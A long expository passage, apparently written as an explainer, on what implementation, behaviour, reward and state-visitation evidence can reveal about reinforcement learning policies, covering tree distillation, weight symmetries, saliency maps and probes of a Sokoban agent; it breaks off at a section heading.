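# What code, observed behaviour, reward and maps of visited states can and cannot show about an agent's policy

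## Policies and the four usual ways of studying them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make decisions by acting and receiving rewards. The environment is everything the agent acts on, such as a maze, a video game, or a simulated robot body and the ground under it. At each time step, the agent observes the state, a description of the environment at that moment, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and yields a reward, a single number that rates the result. The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks an action from what it observes. Some policies are a few lines of code or a table with one row per state, and others are neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers. Programmers write some policies by hand, and artificial evolution produces others by breeding candidates and keeping the best.

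### States, actions and returns

The usual formal model is the Markov decision process. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) gives it five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, a = π(s). A stochastic policy gives each action a a probability π(a|s) of being taken in state s.

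An episode is one run from start to finish, such as a game or a trip through a maze, and its trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in that run. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode. Many algorithms maximise a discounted version, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, which equals the plain sum when γ is 1 and gives later rewards less weight when γ is below 1. For example, if γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 on the third step adds 0.81 to the total. Because the policy or the environment may be random, researchers usually average the return over many episodes.

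Textbooks mostly assume that a policy has no memory and does not change. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) calls such a policy stationary, meaning that it assigns each state a fixed probability distribution over actions. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a wider definition, in which the agent can remember things through an internal state z. The policy chooses an action based on z, and an update function revises z after each new observation. If z is just the state of the environment, this definition reduces to the stationary case.

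### A fork and five policies

An environment with six states illustrates these terms. The states are a start S, two cells u1 and u2 on an upper route, two cells l1 and l2 on a lower route, and a goal. At S the agent goes up into u1 or down into l1. In a route cell it may go forward or wait. Going forward leads from u1 to u2, from l1 to l2, and from either u2 or l2 to the goal. Waiting leaves the agent where it is. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. All other rewards are 0, γ is 1, and the environment is deterministic. The agent starts at S unless an experimenter puts it somewhere else.

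Five policies run on this fork.

| Policy | At S | In u1 and u2 | In l1 and l2 | Memory between episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | up | forward | forward | none |
| Down | down | forward | forward | none |
| Coin | up or down, by a fair toss each episode | forward | forward | none |
| Alternating | up in one episode, down in the next | forward | forward | which way it went last time |
| Brittle Up | up | forward | wait, for ever | none |

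Coin is a stationary policy with π(up|S) = π(down|S) = ½. Alternating is harder to fit into the textbook scheme because its action at S depends on the previous episode. No fixed distribution over actions at S describes it, and by the usual convention each episode begins independently of the one before. The definition with an internal state covers Alternating if z holds the current cell and one extra bit, which the update function flips whenever the agent reaches the goal. Brittle Up is a deterministic policy whose table differs from Up's only in the rows for l1 and l2.

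### How learning and evolution produce policies

Nobody had to design Brittle Up on purpose, as a few steps of a simple learning algorithm will show. Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows from taking action a in state s and choosing well afterwards. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the rule by which the algorithm revises the estimate after each step:

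Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, and α is the learning rate, which sets how far each new experience moves the old estimate.

Suppose α is 0.5, every estimate starts at zero, and the agent goes up and then straight forward in each of its first three episodes. In the first episode only the last step brings a reward, so the estimate for going forward in u2 rises to 0.5 and the rest stay at zero. In the second, the estimate for going forward in u1 rises to 0.25, because it leads to u2, and the estimate in u2 rises to 0.75. In the third, the estimate for going up at S rises to 0.125. The estimate for going down is still zero because the agent has never tried it, so an agent that now takes the action with the highest estimate will go up, even though down is just as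 good. On the lower route it has no basis for choosing between forward and wait, since both estimates are zero. The result is Up if the program breaks such ties in favour of forward, and Brittle Up if it breaks them in favour of waiting. Practical algorithms deliberately take some random actions, which makes this sort of accident less likely but does not rule it out in large environments.

When an environment has too many states for a table, a neural network replaces it. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) are two common algorithms for training such networks. Both adjust the weights of a single network in small steps to increase return, and PPO also limits how far one update may change the policy. Each update produces a slightly different policy, which a researcher can save as a checkpoint and study on its own.

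Evolution begins with a population of policies. It runs each one, gives it a fitness score, lets the fitter ones reproduce, and repeats the process with their offspring. *Evolutionary Policy Optimization* (2025) applies the usual operations to network weights. It copies the best policies unchanged into the next generation (elitism) and also uses them as parents. Crossover mixes the weights of two parents, with a bias towards the fitter, and mutation then adds random noise. The older algorithm NEAT (neuroevolution of augmenting topologies) changes the network's shape as well as its weights. It starts with simple networks, and its mutations add nodes and connections.

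Unlike Q-learning, NEAT turns a whole episode into one fitness value and never assigns credit to single decisions, as *Emergent Charging Coordination in Electric Delivery Fleets* (2026) explains. A candidate that scores well therefore passes on its whole genome, including instructions for situations it never met. Evolution lets those instructions drift, whereas Q-learning would have left them at their starting values. Despite this coarse score, evolution has been used on large networks. In *Deep Neuroevolution* (2017), a simple genetic algorithm that used the final game score as fitness evolved networks of more than four million parameters to choose Atari moves directly from screen pixels. The evolved players did about as well as networks trained by leading reinforcement learning algorithms on many of the 13 games tested, and worse on many others.

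In experiments that combine learning and evolution, "the agent's policy" can refer to more than one policy. The agents in *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments* (2025) inherit a network through NEAT, train it with PPO for 1,000 episodes, and are then scored for fitness over another 100. The genome encodes the policy from before training, which the offspring inherit, but selection acts on the performance of the trained policy. In *Big Brains and Changing Environments* (2026), the weights keep changing while the agent acts, through Hebbian learning, a rule that adjusts each connection according to the activity of the units it joins. Each trial lasts 100 episodes, and only the last 50 count towards fitness. Like Alternating, such an agent carries information from one episode to the next, but it does so in thousands of small weight changes rather than one bit.

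All of these methods produce many policies. The *Big Brains* experiment evaluates 150 networks in each of 1,100 generations, for a total of 165,000 evaluations of 1,000 episodes each. Kanervisto, Kinnunen and Hautamäki (2020) compared training algorithms in *General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit*. They trained five PPO agents and five A2C agents and saved 500 versions of each, or 5,000 checkpoints for one environment. They also ran NEAT and a second evolutionary algorithm, CMA-ES, with populations of 128 to 192 over 256 to 1,024 generations, and kept a quarter of the candidates from every tenth generation. In total they compared roughly 30,000 policies.

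### Four questions about a policy

Someone examining one policy, or 30,000, may want to know several things. The simplest is what the policy does. The policy Up goes from S to the goal by the upper route and never waits. For a policy that controls a walking robot, the answer might be a description of its gait or a table of how often it falls.

Why it does so is a separate question, and "why" has at least two senses. Saulières, who reviewed more than 250 papers on explaining reinforcement learning, describes an earlier survey that distinguishes two kinds of method. One kind finds which features of a state influence the agent's decision. The other traces the agent's behaviour to past experience or to parts of the environment, such as the reward. Up goes up because its table has "up" in the row for S, and it may also go up because its first three training episodes happened to do so. These explanations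 can both be true, and the second can't be inferred from the first.

Another question is what the policy would do in new conditions, which matters most to anyone about to use it outside the settings in which it trained. If a researcher places Up and Brittle Up in l1, one walks to the goal while the other stands still. Records of ordinary episodes from S cannot show that difference, however many the researcher collects, because neither policy enters l1 on its own.

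The remaining question is how a policy differs from many others. Thirty thousand policies form about 450 million pairs, too many to describe one at a time, so the researcher needs a description of each policy in a fixed form and a measure of distance between two descriptions. Kanervisto and colleagues call this combination a behavioural characterisation. Mathematically, they require only that the distance be symmetric and never negative, but it should also grow as the behaviour of two policies diverges. Whoever picks the description decides what counts as a divergence.

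Existing classifications of the field do not follow these four questions. Saulières sorts methods by whether they aim to explain the whole policy, a particular sequence of interactions or a single action, and notes that surveys have not agreed on a common scheme. More than one of the four questions can apply to the same target. For example, one can ask both why the agent took a single action and what would have changed it.

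### Four kinds of evidence and the claim against them

People who study policies have mostly relied on four kinds of evidence. They can read the implementation, which may be source code, a table, or a network's structure and weights. They can watch the agent run or read a log of its trajectories. They can look at its reward, as a return or a fitness score. And they can map the states it visits, usually as a density showing the share of time it spends in each state or region.

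In 2020, Kanervisto and colleagues claimed that these methods fail to describe a policy's behaviour in complex, high-dimensional environments or do not scale to thousands of policies. An environment is high-dimensional when its state takes many numbers to describe, from a few dozen joint readings on a robot to thousands of pixels on a screen. They proposed policy supervectors as an alternative. These are fixed-length lists that summarise the states a policy visits.

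The "or" in this claim means that each kind of evidence needs to have only one of the two failings for the claim to hold. A method that describes a pixel-based agent very well but takes a week per agent would support the claim, and so would a method that handles a million policies in a minute but reveals almost nothing about any of them. To refute the claim for one kind of evidence, someone would have to show that it can handle high dimensions and thousands of policies at the same time.

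The two halves also need different tests, because the dimension of the state and the number of policies vary independently. A single Atari player is one policy, but its state has thousands of pixels. A few thousand checkpoints of an agent that balances a pole on a cart form a large collection of policies, though four numbers describe the state of the cart and pole. Evidence about one case is of little use for judging the other. In each case, "fail" must mean failing to answer a particular question, since watching the Atari player might be enough to learn what it does but not why.

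In their abstract, Kanervisto and colleagues criticise earlier behavioural characterisations on slightly different grounds, citing "lack of expressive power, computational constraint or constraints on the policy or environment". Expressive power corresponds roughly to the first half of the claim and computation to the second. The further complaint, about constraints, is that some descriptions work only for certain agents or tasks. Lists of network weights, for example, cannot be used to compare different types of algorithm. A robot's final position is a useful summary in a maze but has no obvious counterpart in many other environments.

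Their own experiments test large numbers of policies much more than they test high-dimensional states. They chose five simple control tasks so that they could run many policies, and the states in these tasks take 3, 4, 6, 8 and 24 numbers to describe. Only the largest, a two-legged walker, comes close to the few dozen numbers at which a state can fairly be called high-dimensional. For environments that present images, they suggest first training an encoder to compress each image into a short code. That may well work, but the description then depends on what the encoder keeps.

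## Reading rules, programs and small evolved networks

Of the four kinds of evidence, only an agent's implementation covers states that the agent never enters. In ordinary episodes on the fork, Up and Brittle Up have the same trajectory, return and map of visited states, but their tables differ in the rows for l1 and l2. Without the tables, finding this difference requires changing the experiment, for example by starting the agent in l1 or blocking the upper route.

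Written as rules, Up is "at S go up, otherwise go forward", and Brittle Up adds one clause, "on the lower route, wait". Some useful policies are almost as short. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) describes a program that chooses between scheduling rules for jobs. One of its conditions adds a constant and five weighted features, and if the sum is above zero, the program gives priority to the job with the most work remaining. The number of available operations has a weight of +1.20 and the variability of their durations has a weight of −1.84, so, other things being equal, the program picks that rule when there are many available operations with similar durations. Coletta, Vyetrenko and Balch (2023) remark in *K-SHAP*, a study of how to group anonymous trading records by strategy, that the best explanation of a simple policy is often the policy itself, but that this stops being true for complex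 policies.

### Beer's evolved agents

With patience, a researcher can work out how a small neural network operates, even though it has no clauses to read. Randall Beer did this in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003) for an agent whose network he had evolved with a genetic algorithm. The agent can only move sideways, and it has to catch the circles and avoid the diamonds that fall towards it. Beer treated the network, the body and the falling object as one dynamical system, meaning a set of quantities whose current values determine how they change.

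In *May We Have Your Attention*, Goldenberg, Garcowski and Beer describe three levels in that analysis. Beer first characterised the behaviour of the whole system. He then separated the agent from its environment and studied how the two interact to produce the behaviour. Finally, he traced the agent's dynamics to the properties of its neurons. The philosopher Andy Clark, in *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, called the result "a tour de force of detailed dynamical modeling".

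Two of the three levels include the environment because what the network senses next depends on where the agent has just moved. The weights alone therefore do not determine whether it catches a circle. Up also depends on its environment, since its "forward" leads to the goal only because of how the cells connect. *Evolution and Analysis of Minimally Cognitive Model Agents*, Beer's summary of this work, also lists behavioural and psychophysical experiments among the ways to study such agents, so even with these small networks, researchers observed behaviour as well as examining the network.

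Analysing evolved networks by hand is slow. Beer's analysis of one kind of agent on one task filled a long paper. When the group moved on to selective attention, Goldenberg and colleagues had to understand the trade-offs in the task before they could start analysing the agents in detail. Nobody could repeat this for thousands of networks.

### Copying a network into a tree

Another approach is to copy a trained network into a form that people can read. Saulières counts 34 papers that build such a copy, or surrogate, and 54 that train a readable policy from the start. Half of the surrogates are decision trees. A decision tree is a set of nested yes-or-no tests that each compare one number in the state with a threshold. The last answer leads to a leaf, which gives the action to take.

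*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, an algorithm that later work on tree policies often builds on. VIPER runs the network, records the states it visits and its action in each, and fits a tree to these pairs. It then runs the tree, looks up what the network would do in each state the tree reaches, adds the new pairs to the old ones, and fits another tree. After a set number of rounds, it keeps the best tree. VIPER runs the tree because the tree's mistakes take it into states that the network seldom enters.

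VIPER also weights each state s by V(s) − min Q(s, a), the gap between the network's estimate of the return from s and its estimate of the return after the worst action there. In cart-pole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, a state in which one wrong push drops the pole counts for much more than a state in which either push is safe. To play Pong perfectly, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes, while DAGGER, an older method without these weights, needed 7,967. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees still fall short of the best trade-off between size and performance.

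In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) copied ten networks into trees with a related method and a limit of 1,024 leaves. The table compares some of their results with VIPER's.

| Task | Size of tree | Network's return | Tree's return | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 3 nodes | 200 | 200 | Bastani and colleagues |
| Pong | 769 nodes | 21 | 21 | Bastani and colleagues |
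| Half-cheetah | 9,757 nodes | 4,189 | 4,014 | Bastani and colleagues |
| Half-cheetah | up to 1,024 leaves | 8,898 | 5,023 | Ringer and Tokic |
| Two-legged walker | up to 1,024 leaves | 3,917 | 1,815 | Ringer and Tokic |
| Lunar lander (PPO) | up to 1,024 leaves | 149 | 233 | Ringer and Tokic |

Trees copy simple controllers with almost no loss of return. Controllers for the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, are harder to copy. VIPER's tree kept 96% of the network's return but needed 4,878 two-way tests, and so had 4,879 leaves. The smaller tree kept 56% of the return of a much better network. The two experiments used different networks, so they do not isolate the effect of tree size, though Ringer and Tokic also think the limit on leaves is the likely cause of the loss. The Pong result is weak evidence about whether trees can copy policies that work from pixels, because the tree's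 input was seven numbers extracted from the image, such as the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle.

A tree is also well suited to proof. Bastani and colleagues trained a network to play a toy version of Pong with a wall in place of the opponent, and extracted a tree of 31 nodes that played perfectly in 50 test games. They then wrote the tree and the physics of the game as logical formulas and used a solver, a program that checks whether a set of constraints has a solution, to search for a starting position from which the tree would lose. The solver found one in which the ball sets off close to the screen's edge and can get past the paddle, which keeps moving back and forth. This defect, of the same kind as Brittle Up's, had not appeared in the 50 test games. After the researchers added one test at the top of the tree, the solver proved that the tree never loses. All of these checks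 took just under five seconds.

Such proofs need a model of the environment, which the researchers had for toy Pong but not for the Atari game. For the Atari tree, they checked how far the numbers in a state can change before the action changes, a weaker property that needs no model. This took under three seconds per state. A leading tool for verifying networks took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the same five states and ran for an hour on the fifth without producing an answer.

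### Is the copy faithful?

The original toy-Pong network did not lose from the starting position that defeated the tree, but Bastani and colleagues point out that they cannot tell whether it loses from some other position. This uncertainty hardly matters to an engineer who replaces the network with the tree, because the proof is about the tree, but it matters a great deal to anyone who reads the tree to understand the network.

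Researchers usually measure faithfulness by the share of states in which the copy and the original choose the same action. Bastani and colleagues prove that this measure can rank a copy that earns less reward above one that earns more. In their example, the original policy walks left along a corridor and, one step before the end, turns down into a room with a reward of T, the number of time steps allowed. A copy that always goes left agrees with the original everywhere except at the turn, but earns nothing. A copy that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere but reaches another reward of slightly less than T, so it earns over 32 when T is 33.

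A copy that matches a network's actions more often can still earn a lower return. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) made two copies of a network that lands a simulated spacecraft. One was a tree and the other a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the state for each action. The tree chose the network's action in 78% of states and earned 45.6% of its return, while the regression chose it in 73% and earned 198.4%. A high return doesn't show that a copy is faithful either, since a policy that earns twice as much as the original is plainly behaving differently. The same doubt applies to the lunar-lander tree in the table above, which beat its network by 84 points.

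Copying also tends to lose the information that makes the implementation worth reading. Suppose a researcher runs VIPER on Brittle Up. The network's episodes contain only S, u1 and u2, and the simplest tree that fits them is "at S go up, otherwise go forward", which is Up. Running the tree doesn't reveal the difference, because it also goes up. The copy agrees with the original in every visited state and earns the same return, but it is wrong about what the network does on the lower route. Qian and colleagues likewise fit their copies to the states that the policy visits. On the fork, a researcher could query the policy in l1 and l2. When a state consists of many numbers, there are far too many combinations to query, and many of them could never occur. To understand the network itself, researchers can instead look inside it with probes and circuit analysis.

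### Can people predict what a tree will do?

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines simulatability as how well someone with an explanation of a model can predict its outputs. This is a reasonable test of whether a policy is readable, but few researchers run it. Ringer and Tokic use the number of leaves as a proxy and leave user studies to later work, as does *Scheduling That Speaks*. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) cites the cost of such studies and measures running time and memory instead. It also repeats Zachary Lipton's argument that a compact network can be easier to follow than a deep tree.

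In one study, Qian and colleagues gave 50 people a tree copied from a network that plays Ms. Pac-Man and asked which action the tree would choose in each of four states. The values in the questions run into the thousands, which fits a tree in Qian and Zhao's *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) better than the one in the later paper, so both papers probably report the same study. On the 2025 tree, the second question takes three comparisons. Feature 12 is 6,892.5, below its threshold of 14,173.3; feature 4 is 765.0, below 2,304.7; and feature 2 is 6,187.5, below 6,694.6. The tree therefore chooses action 7.

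The 2026 paper charts the answers but gives no accuracy rate in its text. Even a perfect score would show mainly that people can compare three pairs of numbers. The features come from an image-processing network and have no plain meaning, so a participant who correctly answers "action 7" has learned nothing about ghosts or pellets. The printed trees also stop at three levels, but the reported returns are for the full trees. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants read written explanations of agents in a simulated search-and-rescue mission and chose each agent's next move. This tests the written explanations, and a participant could do well without being able to follow a tree. There is good evidence that trees can perform well, but very little that people can predict a policy from a tree large enough to perform well.

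### Nested rules and unused code

A tree with ten levels of tests can have 1,024 leaves, but anyone can trace one state through it in ten comparisons. To learn what the policy does over a whole episode, the reader must also know which leaf follows which as the state changes. In the toy-Pong tree, no single rule produces the paddle's oscillation, which arises when rules for moving left and right alternate. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) draws this distinction for VIPER's larger trees, where a computer can always list the tests behind an action but people cannot carry out the computation themselves.

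Pruning can shorten a tree. Ringer and Tokic count how often the agent uses each node, remove the least used ones, and undo any removal that lowers the return too much. On a version of lunar lander, this cut a tree from 1,024 leaves to 32, while its return fell from 236.5 to 206.4. They check the return after each removal because, they warn, some rarely used nodes turn out to be crucial. That check would not preserve Brittle Up's extra clause, "on the lower route, wait". The agent never uses the clause, so removing it would not lower the return, and the pruned policy would be Up.

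Some clauses are useless. Ringer and Tokic found tests whose two branches lead to the same action, because their copying method does not penalise unnecessary tests. Evolved programs also accumulate useless code. A mutation may insert "if speed is above 5 and below 3, wait", which can never apply, and selection does not favour removing it if length carries no penalty. The reader has to distinguish code that cannot run from code that has not run yet, like the clause in Brittle Up. That requires knowing which states the agent could reach, and no general procedure can determine this for every program.

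### Many weight settings, one policy

Two networks with different weights can compute exactly the same function. Kanervisto, Kinnunen and Hautamäki (2020), in *Policy Supervectors*, which contains the same claim against the four kinds of evidence, mention one cause: some units clip their output at a limit, and a clipped unit gives the same value for many different weights. Other causes apply to every state. A hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, its bias, applies a fixed curve, and passes the result on through its outgoing weights. If the curve is tanh, then tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), so

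2 tanh(3x + 1) = −2 tanh(−3x − 1).

Flipping the sign of a unit's bias and all of its incoming and outgoing weights therefore doesn't change the network's output. Reordering the units in a layer doesn't change it either, as long as each unit keeps its own connections.

Two hidden layers of 64 tanh units are a common size for policies in simple control tasks. One layer has 64! possible orders, and each of its 64 units can have either sign, which makes 64! × 2⁶⁴ settings, or about 2.3 × 10¹⁰⁸. The choices in the second layer are independent of those in the first, so the total is (64! × 2⁶⁴)², about 5 × 10²¹⁶ settings for one and the same policy. (A few of these coincide if two units are identical or a unit's weights are all zero.)

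The distance between two lists of weights is therefore a poor measure of how much two policies differ. The unit above has the numbers 3, 1 and 2, and its flipped twin has −3, −1 and −2. The two lists are about 7.5 apart, though the units do the same thing. Changing the 2 to 0 moves the list by only 2 but removes the unit's effect on the output.

Researchers can align the networks before comparing them. This is easy for exact copies if no bias is zero and no two biases in a layer have the same absolute value. The researcher flips the signs of the weights and bias of every unit with a negative bias, then sorts each layer by bias, which turns all 5 × 10²¹⁶ settings into the same list. Checkpoints that are close together in a single training run may need no alignment, because small updates leave most units in the same roles.

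Networks from separate runs are harder to compare because they are seldom exact copies. In *Agent Embeddings*, Chang, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2019) matched the units of pole-balancing networks by their activity. They ran each network on the same 10,000 states, measured how strongly each unit in one network correlated with each unit in the other, and repeatedly paired the two most similar units that remained. Such a match can be poor, for instance when two units in one network share a job that a single unit does in the other. It also depends on which states the researcher chose, so it is not based on the implementation alone. When the networks differ in size, as those evolved by NEAT usually do, the method needs a way to handle leftover units. Even after a perfect alignment, a tiny change in one weight can alter the agent's action at a decisive state, while a large change elsewhere may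 have no effect.

### Treating weights as data

Chang and colleagues also tried to find what the weights of different networks have in common. They trained 74,000 pole-balancing networks with varying training times, settings and random seeds, which took more than a week of cloud computing. Every network had the same design, with one hidden layer of 30 units and 212 weights in all. They then trained a variational autoencoder to compress each network's weights into 32 numbers, which they called an agent embedding, and to rebuild the weights from those numbers.

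The codes captured some information about performance. Networks rebuilt from points on a straight line between a bad agent's code and a good agent's code performed at levels in between. New networks generated from the codes kept the pole up for an average of 136.7 steps out of a possible 200, compared with 106.7 for the training set and 22 for random actions. But when the researchers trained only on the best group, which averaged 184.9 steps, the generated networks averaged only 116.4. Chang and colleagues concluded that the behaviour of these agents does not directly match the properties of their weights.

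They also reported that good agents make different decisions despite similar internal representations, while bad agents make similar decisions despite dissimilar ones. The evidence for the first claim is weak. In a comparison of ten good and ten bad networks, all generated from the codes, the average mismatch between hidden layers was 2.75 for the good group (standard deviation 1.96) and 3.13 for the bad group (standard deviation 1.7).

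The study shows that a computer can process tens of thousands of implementations, so having that many does not always make reading weights fail. However, the task's state had four numbers, and the networks all shared one small design. The 32 numbers in a code have no obvious meaning to a reader, who would still have to run the rebuilt network to find out what it does.

### Agents with no parameters in common

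None of this helps to compare a network with a set of rules. A decision tree, for example, consists of tests, thresholds and actions, while a network consists of weights and biases, so their parameters can't be aligned or subtracted. Such comparisons do come up. *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks* (2012) evolved two kinds of controller for a version of Beer's catching task, an ordinary neural network and a network of probabilistic gates. Kanervisto and colleagues give the example of two robots that solve the same maze, one with a neural network and the other with rules.

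Copying both agents into decision trees and comparing the trees is not a reliable way to tell whether their policies differ. The same policy can produce different trees, because the same tests can come in a different order, just as it can be produced by different weight settings. A tree also may not match its agent in states missing from the data used to build it. If one robot runs on Up's table and the other on a network that behaves like Brittle Up, both trees will be "at S go up, otherwise go forward", and comparing them will not reveal any difference between the robots.

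## Opening large trained networks

A tree copied from a network can be wrong in states the agent never visited, so learning about the network itself requires examining it directly. In a very small environment, a researcher can draw the whole policy. In *Visualizing and Understanding Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Cohan (2021) trained networks to move a point along a line to a goal. The state was two numbers, position and velocity, and the action was an acceleration. The networks used rectified linear units, which output zero for a negative input and leave a positive one unchanged. Where the same units have positive inputs, the network computes a single linear formula, so the state space divides into regions, each with its own formula. Cohan drew these regions on a plane, including those the agent never enters.

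Drawings like this quickly become impractical beyond two dimensions. Trying 100 values for each number in the state takes 10,000 evaluations for two numbers, 10¹⁶ for eight and 10⁴⁸ for 24. For larger states, researchers use methods that answer narrower questions. Saliency maps show which parts of the input affect the output, probes test what can be read from the network's internal activations, and interventions show what changes when those activations are edited.

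### Which pixels affect the action

To make a saliency map of a video frame, a researcher records the network's score for each action, alters a small part of the frame, runs the network again and measures how much the scores change. Repeating this across the frame produces a heat map. Suppose the score for "left" is 2.0. If blurring the ball lowers it to 1.2 and blurring a brick lowers it to 1.9, the ball appears brighter on the map than the brick.

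This version is called perturbation saliency. Object saliency covers whole objects with the background colour instead of blurring patches. Jacobian saliency calculates how fast each score would change if a pixel changed slightly (the derivative of the score with respect to that pixel), so it doesn't require editing the image. Some networks also contain attention layers, which weight parts of the image differently, and researchers can display those weights as a map.

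A computer can produce such maps for any number of pixel-based agents, but people have to interpret them. In Breakout, the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, and a ball that gets through a gap, or tunnel, can destroy the bricks at the top. Someone who sees a bright tunnel on the map may conclude that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collected 46 claims based on saliency maps from 11 papers. In all 46, researchers interpreted the bright areas as what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also offered an explanation of its behaviour. Only three of the claims came with further experiments. It is hard to say what observation could disprove one of the claims, that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy.

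### Moving the tunnel

Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations by changing the state of the game instead of the picture. Blurring part of a picture produces a frame that the game could never show, and nothing in training determines how the network should respond to it. The researchers used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets an experimenter set the positions of bricks, players and enemies, so the game itself drew every altered frame. They trained their agents with A2C.

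If the Breakout agent had learned to aim at tunnels, a tunnel in another place should also be bright on the map. When the researchers shifted the bricks sideways or reflected them, the brightness around the tunnel changed, even when they moved the ball and paddle to match. This refutes the general explanation, though the agent might still aim at tunnels where its own play usually opens them. The test also measured brightness, not where the paddle sent the ball, so it weakens the map as evidence but doesn't establish what the agent does about a moved tunnel.

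In Amidar, the player has to cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. On the map, the displayed score was often as bright as the player, which suggested that the agent used it as a guide. The researchers tried holding the displayed score constant, counting it down from 3,000, resetting it every few steps and replacing it with random numbers. The agent earned less, usually because it died early, but the brightness of the score over time hardly changed. Correlations between the change in reward and the change in brightness ranged from 0.041 to 0.274. The map correctly showed that the displayed score affects the agent, which a person watching might well have missed, but it gave almost no indication of how much the agent's success depended on that score.

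The third explanation was that enemies look brighter when they are close because the agent has learned to avoid them. In 1,000 frames of ordinary play, one of the five enemies tended to be brighter when it was nearer (r = −0.275), while another showed a weaker tendency the other way (r = 0.119). When the researchers moved the enemies, all five correlations between brightness and distance fell between −0.063 and 0.039, and none was distinguishable from zero.

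Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but do not confirm them. Their results show that a plausible explanation based on these maps can fail when tested, but not how often this happens, because they used only one training algorithm and two games.

Later work, such as *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021), has tried to test saliency maps more rigorously with automatic measures. One measure checks whether a map depends on the network's learned weights, as it should if it describes what the network has learned. Another checks whether the pixels that a map ranks highest influence the agent's decision. A map could pass both checks and still mislead someone who infers an aim from it.

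Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, argue that nobody can verify explanations of Atari agents because nobody knows independently how the networks work. They propose testing explanation methods on the game console, whose workings are completely known. They built two versions of it that support the derivatives used in Jacobian saliency, and both reproduce the memory and screen exactly on all 64 games tested. So far, they have traced how the joystick affects the screen. In a discouraging precedent from 2017, Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated processor from the same family and found patterns that looked meaningful but did not reveal how the processor was organised. Even a method that passes on the console may not work on a trained network, which has no designer's plan to recover.

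### Reading and editing a memory

Researchers use probes and interventions together to look inside a network, and Alternating, the policy that takes the upper and lower routes in turn, shows why. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some fact from a network's activations. At S, the agent's observation is the same in every episode, so it doesn't reveal which route the agent will take, but a probe on the agent's memory bit could predict the route every time.

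Suppose the agent also had a second bit that recorded the last route, but nothing in the policy used it. A probe on the second bit would predict the last route just as accurately. The researcher has to change each bit to find out which one the policy uses. Flipping the first bit before an episode sends the agent the other way, while flipping the second has no effect.

Most probes are linear. If g is a list of activations, the probe computes a score for each possible answer k,

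lₖ = wₖ · g,

and chooses the answer with the highest score. Training sets the weights wₖ. A probe this simple has little capacity to work out the answer by itself, so if it succeeds, the network has probably done most of the work. Researchers check this by training a second probe on the raw observation and comparing the two. The weights are also useful for interventions, since adding wₖ to the activations pushes them towards answer k.

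### Probing a Sokoban agent for plans

In the puzzle Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets but cannot pull them, so one bad push can make a level impossible to solve. Agents with a 2019 design called the deep repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) play it well without being given a model of how the board changes. They also solve more levels if they have to stand still for a few steps first, possibly because this gives them more time to compute. Researchers suspected that these agents planned ahead, but a large set of learned rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour.

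*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) looks for plans inside one of these agents. The agent's input is an 8-by-8 board with seven numbers per square, or 448 numbers. Its network has three layers with 32 channels each, and a channel is a grid of activations with the same layout as the board. At every time step, the network runs through its layers three times, in rounds called ticks, and carries its activations forward to the next step.

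The researchers guessed that a plan would consist of facts about individual squares. For each square, they trained one probe to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another to predict the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe's output was up, down, left, right or never. They determined the correct outputs from what happened in the rest of the episode. They trained the probes on data from 3,000 episodes and tested them on data from another 1,000.

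Bush and colleagues calculated an F1 score for each of the five answers and averaged them. F1 combines the share of a probe's guesses that are right with the share of real cases that it finds. Plain accuracy would have been a poor measure because the agent never touches most squares, so a probe that always answered "never" would score well. In their charts, probes that read the network's activations score far higher than probes that read the board. A 160-weight probe that reads only the 32 activations at a single square does almost as well as one that also reads the neighbouring squares. The information about each square is therefore mostly stored at the matching position in the network.

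The probes' outputs, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected routes from the boxes to the targets. Bush and colleagues followed these arrows from tick to tick. In examples they chose by eye, routes grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several at a time, and longer routes replace some of them when the obvious way is blocked. In a more systematic test, they made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes. Over the 15 ticks in those steps, the arrows became more accurate predictions of what the agent later did.

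### Changing the plan

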